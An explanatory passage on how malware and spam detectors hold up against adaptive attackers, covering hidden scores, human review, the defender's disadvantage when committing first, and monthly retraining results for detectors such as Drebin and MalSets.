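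Hiding the detector's exact score seems to help only a little. Attackers who knew which features the detector used succeeded 82.8% of the time when they saw only its verdicts, and 89.5% when they also saw the scores and kept only the additions that lowered them.

Human review can help a lot when the model picks the right cases. Incer and colleagues cite a detector by Miller and colleagues that caught 72% of malware on its own and 89% when it could refer a small number of programs to an analyst. The second models that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested can similarly hold back suspicious programs for further analysis, but an attacker who evades both models also avoids the analyst.

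### Who moves last?

Suppose a company can choose between two spam filters. One lets through 10% of spam with its text in images and 80% of spam with misspelt words. The other has these rates reversed. If the company has to commit to one filter first, spammers choose the trick it handles badly and 80% of their spam gets through, compared with 10% if the company can see the trick before choosing.

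More generally, let $L(d, a)$ be the defender's loss from defence $d$ against attack $a$. Then

$$\max_a \min_d L(d, a) \;\le\; \min_d \max_a L(d, a)$$

The left side is the loss when the defender responds to a known attack, and the right side is the loss when the defender commits first. The inequality always holds because the best response to a known attack can't be worse than a defence chosen without knowing the attack.

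In practice both sides keep adapting, so the loss depends on how quickly each one does. If the company needs a month to switch filters and spammers need a day to change tricks, the spammers will usually have made the latest change, and the loss will be close to 80%. The defender also has to notice the attack before responding to it.

Herzog and colleagues tested a version of this over 30 months. Each month, the attacker altered every malicious app using full knowledge of the current detector. Analysts then labelled 400 apps, usually those the detector had classified with the least confidence, and the detector was trained on them. In a harder version, the attacker also changed the apps until the detector's confidence was too high for them to be sent for review. The table gives the attack success rate.

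| Detector | Retraining without attacked apps | Retraining with attacked apps | Same, but attacker also avoids review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Boosted decision trees | 100% | 80.7% | 82.9% |
| DeepDrebin | 100% | 55.4% | 49.5% |
| Set network without the monotonic rule | 96.5% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| MalSets | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Retraining greatly helped the set network but did not help Drebin. These rates count only malware that the detector would have caught without the attack, so F1 is a more complete measure. The set network's F1 was 48.1 without attacks. Under attack, it was 36.7 when the network could learn from attacked apps, close to MalSets' 38.4. A defender who retrains every month and seldom faces attacks might reasonably prefer the set network, but its F1 fell to 30.3 when the attacker also avoided review.

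The attacker used the same collection of harmless code throughout, which probably made the defender's task easier. McFadden and colleagues found that protection weakened when attackers could use code the defender hadn't trained on. KataGo, even after repeated retraining, remained vulnerable to the next variation of a known attack.

Retraining on attacked files can also increase false alarms. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that earlier attempts drastically increased them. Retraining also gives attackers a chance to plant misleading examples in the training data, which a monotonic rule doesn't prevent.

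The monotonic guarantee against added content holds even if attackers adapt after the detector is deployed, so it is most valuable where updates are slow. A monotonic detector still needs retraining because malware changes for other reasons. Incer and colleagues trained one on data up to March 2013, and it caught 57.1% of the malware that arrived next, with false alarms on 1.0% of harmless programs. By June 2014, it caught 44.3% of new malware and raised false alarms on 4.6% of harmless programs.
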